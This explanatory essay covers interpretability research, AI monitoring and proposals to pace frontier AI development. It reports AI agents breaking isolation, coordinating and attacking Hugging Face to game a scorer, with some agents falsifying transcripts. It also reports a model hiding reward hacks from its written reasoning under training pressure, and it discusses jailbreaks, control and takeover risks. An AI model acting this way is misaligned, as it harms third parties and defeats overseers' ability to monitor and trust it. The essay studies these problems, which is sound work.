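Anthropic's interpretability team kept full understanding as its main long-term aim for longer. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved substantially over the previous year towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that there is more misbehaviour to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Someone has to find out why and explain it to the public. The team also wants to predict how training will affect later models.

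The other main reason is that models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Developers can often catch problems by reading the steps a model writes before it answers. But according to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, developers will have to rely more on monitors that read activations.

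Lindsey says the team has found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms but is having more success turning activations into text. These tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The admission is more persuasive because Anthropic has strong reasons to overstate how well its tools work. It invested heavily in full reverse-engineering and hoped to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability. The change of plan is weaker evidence that the original goal is impossible, because companies can move people from a promising long-term project to more urgent work. Both companies have moved most clearly towards diagnosis and monitoring, where incomplete explanations can already help.

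### The case for carrying on

Cammarata, by contrast, now believes that the outlook for reverse-engineering "may be far better" than he had feared, because he thinks most individual neurons are readable. Researchers could study a network directly instead of training a second network to approximate it, and AI agents could run experiments on a scale that people can't.

If he is right, two of the obstacles Google DeepMind lists, superposition and the errors of sparse autoencoders, would matter much less. The others would remain, since a model with readable neurons can still compensate for damage and spend hours on a task. Outsiders also can't check whether his findings apply to the secret designs of the leading commercial models, as testingthewaters notes.

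AI agents could make explanations much easier to find, but not necessarily shorter. Lillicrap and Kording raised the possibility in 2019 that people could never understand a network trained on complex tasks but that some superhuman AI could. People would then have an explanation they couldn't follow, and would have to trust the AI that it was correct.

### The 2027 target

In April 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that within five to ten years interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. This "MRI for AI", as he called it, would look for a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit. Amodei worried that 2030 to 2035 would be too late, because extremely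 powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

Anthropic's 2027 target is to find most of a model's problems. This is less demanding than ruling out every problem but more demanding than monitoring, because some of the problems will be ones that nobody has listed. It is hard to know whether Anthropic has met the target, because researchers would need to know how many problems a model has, and they know this only when they have planted the problems themselves. In 2025, one of Anthropic's auditing agents found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but it did so by talking to the models rather than by looking inside them.

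As of December 2026, Anthropic doesn't appear to have met the target. A tool that reliably detected most problems would be an obvious primary line of defence, and Lindsey says the team's tools are not ready for that. The new plan doesn't abandon the target and may be a better way to reach it, since detecting problems doesn't require a complete explanation. But the target date is weeks away, or about a year away if "by 2027" means by the end of that year, and the team's 18-month horizon runs to the middle of 2028. The models are also changing in the meantime. In 2025 Amodei estimated that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. Anthropic had found about 30 million in a medium-sized model, and he noted that its most capable models were more complicated still.

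## The argument for studying existing systems first

Amodei set the 2027 target because he thinks interpretability is in a race with the models it tries to explain. Some people go further and conclude that developers should put less into the next model and more into the ones they already have. The argument runs like this:

1. AI capabilities are growing faster than people's understanding of AI systems.
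2. Without that understanding, nobody can put a limit on the serious risks.
3. More study of present systems would produce useful understanding.
4. Much of what people learn would carry over to later systems.

Therefore, developers should move effort and time from building the next system to studying present ones.

Putting more effort into studying existing systems is different from taking more time before building new ones. A company could move half its researchers to interpretability and still release models on schedule. It could also delay a model for six months and learn nothing about the last one. The best-known versions of the argument combine effort and time in different proportions.

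### From the open letter to the race

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) on 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter criticised developers for racing to build systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". It asked every laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. It also said researchers should refocus on improving today's best systems in eight ways, including making them more interpretable. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that the pause would not ban all AI research or systems already on the market.

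More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but the companies did not pause. Max Tegmark, who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected them to stop, and blamed competition between them. A six-month pause would probably have done little for interpretability, since Anthropic did not publish its first sparse autoencoder for a commercial model until 2024, more than a year after the letter.

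Amodei put the argument differently in 2025. He thinks the technology's progress is unstoppable ("We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it"), so he mostly asks for more researchers to work on interpretability and for laws that make companies disclose how they test their models. He supports a delay only if export controls on chips give democracies a lead of a year or two over China. They could then use part of that lead to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. Without such a lead, he thinks a slowdown is essentially impossible.

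He calls it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such powerful systems work, yet his company has kept building stronger ones.

### Whether the gap is growing

Hardly anyone in the field disputes that capabilities are ahead of understanding, but it is harder to show that the gap is growing, because the two can't be measured in the same unit. Park thinks it is growing, and describes a result from May 2026, when a general-purpose OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The same day, nine mathematicians published a paper that checked the argument and rewrote it for human readers. The paper explained the proof well, but not the model that found it.

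Interpretability has also advanced quickly. Amodei pointed out in 2025 that a year earlier nobody could trace a language model's steps or identify millions of concepts inside it.

A rough way to compare the two is by how old a model is when researchers explain something about it in detail. GPT-2 small was three years old when Wang and colleagues published their circuit for "Mary" and "John". Claude 3.5 Haiku was about a year old when Goel's team explained why it picked wrong answers under harm pressure, and Anthropic had released much stronger models by then. Llama-3.1-8B came out in 2024, and the account of how it adds months is from 2026.

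The newer tools that turn activations into words don't have this delay. Anthropic used them on Claude Opus 4.6 while it was still developing the model. But their descriptions are rough and contain many false details, so quick, rough understanding is keeping up with new models better than careful understanding is. If the sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since February 2026 continues, careful understanding will probably fall further behind.

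People baked bread for thousands of years without knowing what yeast was, so a gap in understanding isn't a problem in itself. For AI systems, it matters only if it leaves serious risks that nobody can limit.

### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Developers can gather evidence about risk without understanding a model's internals, mainly by testing its behaviour and reading the reasoning it writes before answering. Tests can't rule out rare failures, and they mislead people if the model recognises that it is being tested. Written reasoning seems more promising, because a model often needs to write out the steps of a hard problem to solve it. If it is planning something bad over many steps, the plan should appear in the text.

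However, training can make a model's written reasoning differ from its actual plan. Suppose developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating. The model can avoid the penalty equally well by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it.

Google did this by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts here are reward hacks, ways to get a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

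| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the written reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions themselves | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a hypothetical batch of tasks, the model takes 100 shortcuts at the start of training, of which it mentions 89 and omits 11. If the number of shortcuts rises by 26% by the end of training, as the signs in the solutions suggest, it takes 126, of which it mentions 80 and omits 46. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would think that shortcuts had fallen by about 10%, even though the total had risen by 26%.

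In a comparable run where the penalty didn't take the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning hacking at a roughly constant rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. But this was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, and developers can avoid the mistake by leaving the reasoning alone, as Google says it does. Before the penalty took effect, the model mentioned nearly nine in ten of its shortcuts, so reading the reasoning was a fairly good way to detect them.

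Other causes are harder to avoid. Lindsey warns that stronger models can solve more problems without writing the steps down. Some models also have a lot of control over what they write. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test for it did not exist yet. This is a small argument for studying existing systems, since people discovered an important fact about the model only by going back to it after release.

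### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the ability of tens of thousands of AI agents to break into software. Flaws in the test made some of the tasks impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents' main motive was to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents were looking for a general way to get passing scores on impossible tasks, not mainly trying to steal the answers. The agents thought the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. As far as the investigators know,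 OpenAI had never built such a check, and the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

The agents also knew that the attack was outside their task. VandeHei and Allen quote one agent's reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

This incident is a weaker reason to study models' internals than it seems, although people cite it as one. The agents had written down what they were doing and why, but nobody at OpenAI read it in time. Fortune (2026) reports that the company learned of the breach a week afterwards. Better isolation would have prevented the attack, and closer monitoring could have caught it early. OpenAI seems to have drawn the same lesson, since according to VandeHei and Allen it slowed its most advanced training to strengthen security.

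Still, it's hard to see how ordinary testing would have predicted the attack, which grew out of impossible tasks, a way to communicate and hundreds of agents working together. The investigation also depended heavily on the agents' honesty in their written reasoning. The researchers had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record, always on a small scale. Researchers studying a model that wrote less, or falsified more, might not find a motive.

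### Safeguards that don't need an explanation

An obvious objection to the premise about risk is that people control many things they don't understand. A zoo, for example, can keep tigers behind a fence without understanding their psychology. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon describes several controls, including safeguards that act while the model is running, monitoring after launch, action against users' accounts and restricted access to some capabilities. It also covers "AI control", which seeks protections that would hold even if the model were trying to defeat them.

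A developer can also argue that a model isn't capable of the harm in question. Google DeepMind did this for scheming, which means secretly working against the people in charge. If a model can't scheme well enough to cause serious damage, the developer doesn't have to find out whether it would try. Barrett (2026) reviewed this argument from outside the company, using a method used to assess safety claims in other kinds of engineering. Such an argument can be sound, but only for a time, because developers are working to make models more capable.

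Park suggests a safeguard that might last longer. When an AI system gives advice with serious consequences, it should have to state the claims the decision depends on in a form that a simple program can check. The check doesn't depend on how the system found its argument, just as a mathematician can check a proof by someone they distrust. Park admits that a valid proof can start from false assumptions or answer the wrong question. A claim such as "this email won't manipulate the reader" would also be hard to state precisely enough to check.

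Developers usually rely on several safeguards at once. If each of three safeguards misses one bad action in 100, and their failures are independent, all three will miss the same action once in a million. But the safeguards can also fail together, for example when two AI monitors share a blind spot with the model they are watching and the human reviewer trusts them. If all three fail together in one case in 1,000, the combined failure rate is about one in 1,000, a thousand times higher. Testing each safeguard separately wouldn't show the difference. To know whether the failures are independent, developers need to know something about why they happen.

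So the premise is too strong. Developers can limit the risk from a model they don't understand if it is weak enough or well enough contained. Such limits become less reliable as models get stronger, and the July attack got through isolation that OpenAI had thought adequate.

### Steam engines and alchemy

Researchers have already gained some useful understanding by studying existing systems. They found the badly translated training examples that made Claude answer in Russian, and three teams discovered a goal that colleagues had planted in a model. Such findings are useful even if a complete explanation is out of reach. A more interesting objection is that understanding comes from building new systems, so developers who stopped building to study existing ones would learn less.

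This dispute is older than chatbots. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht won an award at NIPS, then the main machine learning conference, for a paper from ten years earlier. According to *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy, full of tricks that work well in practice but that people understand very poorly.

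Yann LeCun, who had helped invent modern neural networks and was then running AI research at Facebook, called this insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. The telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, but Sadi Carnot did not publish the first theory of how much work such an engine could do until 1824. Theorists, LeCun wrote, prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance. He added that researchers had once neglected neural networks for over ten years because the networks lacked mathematical guarantees, although they worked.

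He is right about the history, and his point applies to interpretability too. Nobody could have discovered how Llama adds six months to August before somebody built Llama. But this shows only that researchers need systems to study, and they already have far more than they can handle. Carnot wrote about engines that already existed and didn't have to wait for a bigger one.

Rahimi and Recht weren't asking for a slowdown either. They say so in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), where they explain that they wanted better experiments more than new mathematics. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi says the problem was teaching, because newcomers see something that looks like magic when nobody explains it in terms of small parts.

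One of their own examples shows how much a little explanation can help. Someone's training run had broken down after a change in how the software rounded numbers, and the talk presented this as a sign of how fragile the methods were. A colleague then found the cause. The training procedure, called Adam, has a setting β₂, normally 0.999, and at step t it divides by

1 − β₂^t

The new rounding had turned 0.999 into 1, so the procedure was dividing by zero. This was an ordinary bug, though it had looked like a deep mystery, and anybody who knew the cause could fix it in a minute.

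In VentureBeat, the machine ethicist Thomas Krendl Gilbert replies to LeCun that earlier engineers built on natural science they already understood, but LeCun's example of early steam engines shows that this wasn't always true. Gilbert's point about size is better. He says the same theory covers a dam across a stream and one across a large river, but nobody has a theory like that for large language models. Developers can use scaling laws to predict how a bigger model's loss will change, but not how its behaviour will.

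### Failures that cannot be undone

People learned to build safe steam engines partly through disasters. Boilers exploded throughout the nineteenth century, and one explosion on the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* in 1865 killed more than 1,000 people. In the 1830s the US government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to experiment on boilers and find out why they burst, and Congress later required inspections. This research began well before physicists had settled the laws of thermodynamics, and it is close to what supporters of studying existing AI systems want.

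Trial and error worked for boilers because each explosion was limited, so survivors could examine the wreckage and build a better one. The main reply to LeCun is that a sufficiently powerful AI system might fail in a way nobody can correct, for example by taking control from the people who run it. Trial and error is then a bad method even if each trial is fairly safe. If every new generation of models had a 5% chance of an irreversible failure, the chance of getting through ten generations without one would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If failures were recoverable, people could learn from the first and make a second less likely.

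The 5% is invented, and the disagreement is largely about what the real figure is. Someone who thinks it is one in a million has no reason to give up LeCun's method. Studying existing models can't settle the disagreement, since none of them has caused such a failure.

The July attack is consistent with both sides' views. It was a recoverable failure, and people learned a great deal from it, much as LeCun would expect. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a personal guess, but the reasoning behind the worry is sensible. Learning from small failures works only if they keep happening before a large one does, and a more capable system may make fewer obvious mistakes.

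Steam engines also differ from AI models in that people search the models for weaknesses, and the models may sometimes search for weaknesses in the systems that contain them. Ciphers are a closer comparison, because people try to break them too. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* also says cryptography was a kind of alchemy until Claude Shannon, and Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, gave it a theory. Designers judged the older ciphers mostly by whether anyone had broken them, and users sometimes trusted a cipher for years after their enemies had broken it. Developers are in much the same position with jailbreaks, because they judge a model's defenses mostly by whether anyone has got past them, and they may not know when someone has.

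### Using stronger models to study models

Perhaps the best argument for continuing to build new models is that stronger ones will do interpretability better than people can. Current models already label features and run whole investigations. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of AI computation to read the transcripts of the July attack, but the agents' mistakes still held them back. With a more reliable model they would surely have learned more. Google also reports that some parts of AI research are becoming automated without significantly speeding up the research overall, which suggests that current models can't yet do this kind of research alone.

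Each new model is a better tool for studying AI systems, but it is also harder to understand, so it is most useful for explaining the models that came before it. Developers who followed this argument consistently would use each new model to study its predecessors for a while before training the next one, which is quite close to what the opposing side is asking for.

Better AI agents will help interpretability a great deal if the field is held back by a shortage of skilled labour, but they may mainly add to the number of plausible explanations if the obstacle is telling which ones are true. The results so far point partly to the second problem, since tools for reading activations did not help agents predict a model's behaviour, and a real model has no known answer planted in it to check the agents' reports against.

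None of this applies to existing models. A developer could start spending far more of their working time on interpretability tomorrow, without training a new model.

### What carries over to the next model

If a detailed study takes a year and developers replace their models every four months, a finding that applies to only one model is out of date before it is published. The argument for studying existing systems first therefore depends heavily on findings that also apply to later models. This matters less if new models arrive more slowly, because each finding stays useful for longer.

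Some findings do seem to last from one model to the next. Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhymes at the line break, and Claude Opus 4.6 apparently did too. Training GPT-4o on bad examples of one narrow kind made it misbehave generally, and the same happened with small open models. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the activations controlled whether a chat model refused requests, in all 13 open models they examined.

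Finer details carry over much less well. Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons had close counterparts in the other models. Networks that add numbers as on a clock face can use the Clock method or the Pizza method. Llama turned out not to use circles of twelve to handle months, though they had looked like the obvious way to do it.

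These results are compatible. Models learn from similar text with similar objectives, so most models probably find the same solution when it is much better than the others. When several solutions are about equally good, the one a model learns depends on its random starting point or a detail of its design. Earlier findings can therefore suggest where to look in a new model, but not exactly what researchers will find there.

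Developers already apply findings about one model to later ones, though cautiously. Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the people using it, and set conditions under which the same assessment would cover a later model. Claude Opus 4.1, a modest update, met them. Because the conditions require similar capabilities and risks, the assessment would not cover a much more capable model, which is the kind people would most want assessed.

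Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a model that had only been through pretraining and trained it on Gemini's examples of good replies, leaving out later stages such as reinforcement learning. Surprisingly, these two stages seemed to account for most of the properties that matter for safety. If this were true in general, researchers would know which part of training to study. But the team was similarly careful, warning against applying the result to other companies' models and saying it may change in future versions of Gemini.

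Methods carry over to new models better than findings do. Anthropic developed the J-lens on Claude, and an improved version, the J++ lens, has a public demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B, an open Chinese model. The October issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* explains that the new version sorts the activations into clusters, computes a separate table for each, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings, which keeps noisy positions from corrupting the average. Researchers can reuse this method on other models, though they have to recompute the tables for each one.

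A big change in design could make even the methods for studying AI systems less useful. Almost everything researchers know about language models is about transformers. When Cammarata retrained an old image network, he found that design can matter a lot.

Some researchers object that the most serious problems appear only in frontier models, so studying weaker ones misses them. In 2023, Anthropic gave this as a reason for building frontier models itself, saying that many of its most serious concerns might arise only in systems close to human ability. Some evidence supports this. A small model that can't tell a test from real use can't behave differently during tests, and no small model could have helped to organise the July attack.

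This is a good reason to study today's strongest models and not only GPT-2. It also means outside researchers, who mostly have smaller models, can't do all the work. But it is a weaker argument for building the next model, because developers have not finished studying the problems in the current ones. It would be convincing if someone could name a danger that developers need to understand, that no current model shows even mildly, and that they could study safely once it appeared.

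### Understanding also helps developers build faster

Understanding AI systems has effects beyond safety. Rahimi and Recht wanted more explanation partly because it would make researchers more productive. Amodei points out that companies can't use AI for some valuable purposes because nobody can explain its decisions. One example is assessing mortgages, where the law may require an explanation. Better interpretability would open those markets and bring in more money for building models. Findings can also help people who want to remove safeguards. Once researchers knew which direction in a model's activations controls refusal, people could use it to make open models stop refusing.

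The clearest example of understanding that sped up progress is the scaling law behind Chinchilla, which came from studying the training process and showed developers how to get a better model for the same computing power. Research on finished models, such as the search for a planted goal or the work on harm pressure, has so far given developers much less obvious help in making models stronger. Someone who accepts the argument for studying existing systems first therefore has reason to prefer research on finished models.

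The two kinds are hard to separate, however. Researchers who learn why a model fails at month calculations that run past December have also learned what to fix. If enough findings are like that, moving researchers from building to studying could leave the gap between capabilities and understanding about as wide as before, because the findings would help the remaining builders work faster. Developers would then have to limit how fast they use the findings, as well as assign more people to studying.

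## What slowing down would involve and whether it would buy understanding

People who want AI developers to slow down can mean different things. In a full pause, developers stop training anything stronger than the models they have, as the 2023 open letter asked. With pacing, developers keep increasing capabilities, but more slowly. A developer can also train a model on schedule and delay its release, which keeps it from the public but not from the company's own researchers. Or a company can keep building at full speed and move more researchers and computing power to interpretability.

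### How far behind the researchers would be

Suppose a developer releases a new model every four months and a thorough study of one takes twelve months. A team that starts studying a model on its release day will finish as the model's third successor comes out. These numbers are invented, but Claude 3.5 Haiku was about a year old when researchers explained its wrong answers under harm pressure.

| Months between models | Months per study | Generations behind when the study ends | Time with a finished study of the newest model |
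|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 3 | None |
| 12 | 12 | 1 | None |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | None |
| 12 | 4 | 0 | 8 months in every 12 |

Either slowing releases to one a year or studying each model three times faster puts researchers one generation behind instead of three. But with only one of these changes, each study ends just as the next model arrives, so nobody ever has a finished study of the newest model. With both, researchers have one for most of the year.

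The table counts models but doesn't measure how much each one improves. If a developer releases a model once a year but its engineers keep working at full speed, each model may contain three steps' worth of progress. The study is then only one release behind, but the gap in ability is as large as before. Delaying releases therefore does less for understanding than slowing the growth of capabilities, though it gives the developer time to study a model before the public uses it.

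A single delay also helps only once. If the next model comes six weeks late and later models return to the usual four-month interval, a study already under way will finish two generations behind instead of three, but the study after it will again finish three behind.

Slowing down also means waiting longer for stronger models that could help with the research. Suppose each new model makes researchers 1.5 times as fast. If a new model comes out every four months, a study that would have taken twelve months takes about nine, because two new models arrive during the study. After a year, researchers are 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 times as fast, and a new study of the same size takes less than four months. With one model a year, they would be only 1.5 times as fast by then, and the study would take eight months. On these assumptions, people who want to hurry have a good case.

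But if each new model also takes 1.5 times as much work to explain as the last, the two effects cancel. Every study on the fast schedule then takes about nine months, and researchers stay two generations behind indefinitely. On the yearly schedule, they stay one behind. The result therefore depends heavily on whether models' ability to explain improves faster than the difficulty of explaining them grows, which nobody has measured.

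### What Amodei asked for in September

In 2025 Amodei thought a slowdown was essentially impossible unless democracies had a lead over China. On 12 September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argues for slowing the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He wrote that two things had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He fears this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents that behaved no better could take over the entire internet.

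Amodei's stated aim is more time for risk prevention in general, and understanding is only part of that. According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), he names four areas that would benefit:

- operational excellence, which includes careful monitoring and catching problems in training data;
- alignment, which means training models to behave as intended;
- interpretability;
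- testing and evaluation.

Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment.

He also says he didn't support a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", which is close to the argument for studying existing systems first. The comparison with bacteria is a bit unfair to interpretability, though, because researchers were still learning useful things from GPT-2, which is much weaker than the models the 2023 letter was about.

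Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would let independent evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help to do this because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He said explicitly that pacing progress does not mean halting training.

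Sam Altman replied the same day in a post quoted by Reece (2026) in *Pacing the frontier*: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He said that OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks and promised that it too would have evaluators with "employee-like access". He didn't say in the post what OpenAI would do with any extra time. Parekh (2026) adds in *AI* that Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia did not.

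President Trump rejected the idea, saying it would give China an advantage and calling the premise a "sick conspiracy", according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). By mid-October, however, Anthropic had signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators, a much smaller commitment than slowing down.

### Five principles and a draft law

On 30 November Amodei followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out five principles for a federal law:

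1. Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit evaluators with employee-like access.
4. A speed limit would apply to recursive self-improvement. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. An agency could lengthen this period.
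5. The law would block training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fourth principle is the most interesting for interpretability. If safety researchers could use the new model during the waiting period, they would have the best available tool for studying existing models before anyone used it to build the next model. This would partly answer the objection that slowing down deprives researchers of better tools. But sixty days is short compared with a year-long study, even with a much better tool.

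Some members of Congress want to give the government more direct control. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If a new model appeared every four months, four more generations would arrive before then.

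### What the companies have done

Anthropic has postponed pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that no incident caused the delay and that the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, which detect attempts to use a model for harm. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from building capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are now following.

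Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, a few weeks before it announced the pause. OpenAI slowed down after the Hugging Face attack for security reasons, not to study its models.

Anthropic has also adopted its own waiting period, though a much shorter one than Amodei wants in law. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Parekh notes that Anthropic can still use the model for safety and security work.

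In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, uses his group's model to estimate how much delay these measures would cause. Six weeks without pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Keeping the 14-day wait for every new AI model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60 to 90 day wait would delay it by about two months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, so the exact numbers don't mean much. But it is plausible that a wait applied to every model would cause a longer delay than a single pause, because the waits add up.

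The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström estimates a longer delay and is still appalled by how short it is. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he assumes that six more generations of Claude will be enough to reach a model nobody can stop, and that progress halts completely during each 14-day wait, for a total of 84 days. He compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85.

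### Outsiders inside the laboratories

The companies have made more visible progress on admitting evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The stated aim is for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. This is useful for accountability, but even if METR achieved it, METR would still not know how Claude works, because Anthropic doesn't know either.

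OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. One is Goodfire, where Cammarata works. Its interpretability researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's staff monitor and debug training, and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair, but it is also one of the few steps since September that is specifically about understanding models.

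The other three are METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, which will put six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. It can't publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Critics say this isn't what Altman promised. One critic, Sydney Von Arx, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026). The restrictions matter for understanding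 as well as accountability, because OpenAI found the cause of the goblin habit in its own records, and an outsider would have needed to know which records to ask for.

### If only one company stops

Anthropic has given the standard objection to one laboratory pausing alone, which is that this "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

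Häggström thinks this gets the ethics wrong. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), a position that people worried about AI have recently debated. But the objection is about consequences, so his principle answers it only if stopping would cause a delay, and the delay might be very small if a rival takes over immediately.

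If one company stopped building new models while others continued, its staff could finish studying the models they had, and some of their findings and most of their methods would probably apply to other companies' models. But the strongest models would soon belong to a competitor, and only that competitor could study their internals.

Amodei prefers to lead by example until the law catches up. He calls this a "race to the top", in which good practices at one company attract staff and customers, which pushes others to copy them. He admits that this works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore running two races at once, and that the "top" it is heading for is still badly inadequate.

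### China

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Parekh cites Amodei's estimate that US laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If a thorough study takes twelve months, a pause that used up the entire lead would allow at most one round of studies.

Amodei argues that the US has ways to hold China back, such as tighter export controls on chips, and that its lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He still calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might develop advanced AI first.

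Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead. He therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing.

They disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take. The history of interpretability somewhat supports Lifland's longer estimate. Three years after Anthropic's early sparse autoencoders, its tools still aren't ready to be a primary line of defence, though AI agents may make the next three years more productive.

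### Late cures

Delay would do harm if AI is as useful as its developers expect. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If a future system would save 10 million lives a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, getting it six weeks later would mean about 1.2 million more deaths.

Whether that is worth it depends on what the delay achieves. In a world of 8 billion people, avoiding a 1 in 7,000 chance of everyone dying saves about the same number of lives on average. People should accept a delay if they think it would reduce the risk by much more than that, but not if they think it would do nothing for safety. The calculation also leaves out the new uses people can keep finding for the models they already have.

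A six-week delay in training probably delays the benefits by less than six weeks. If Lifland is right that it puts off dangerous capabilities by only a few days, it may put off cures by only a few days too. It would be odd to weigh a six-week delay in cures against a delay of only a few days in dangerous capabilities.

### Who is asking

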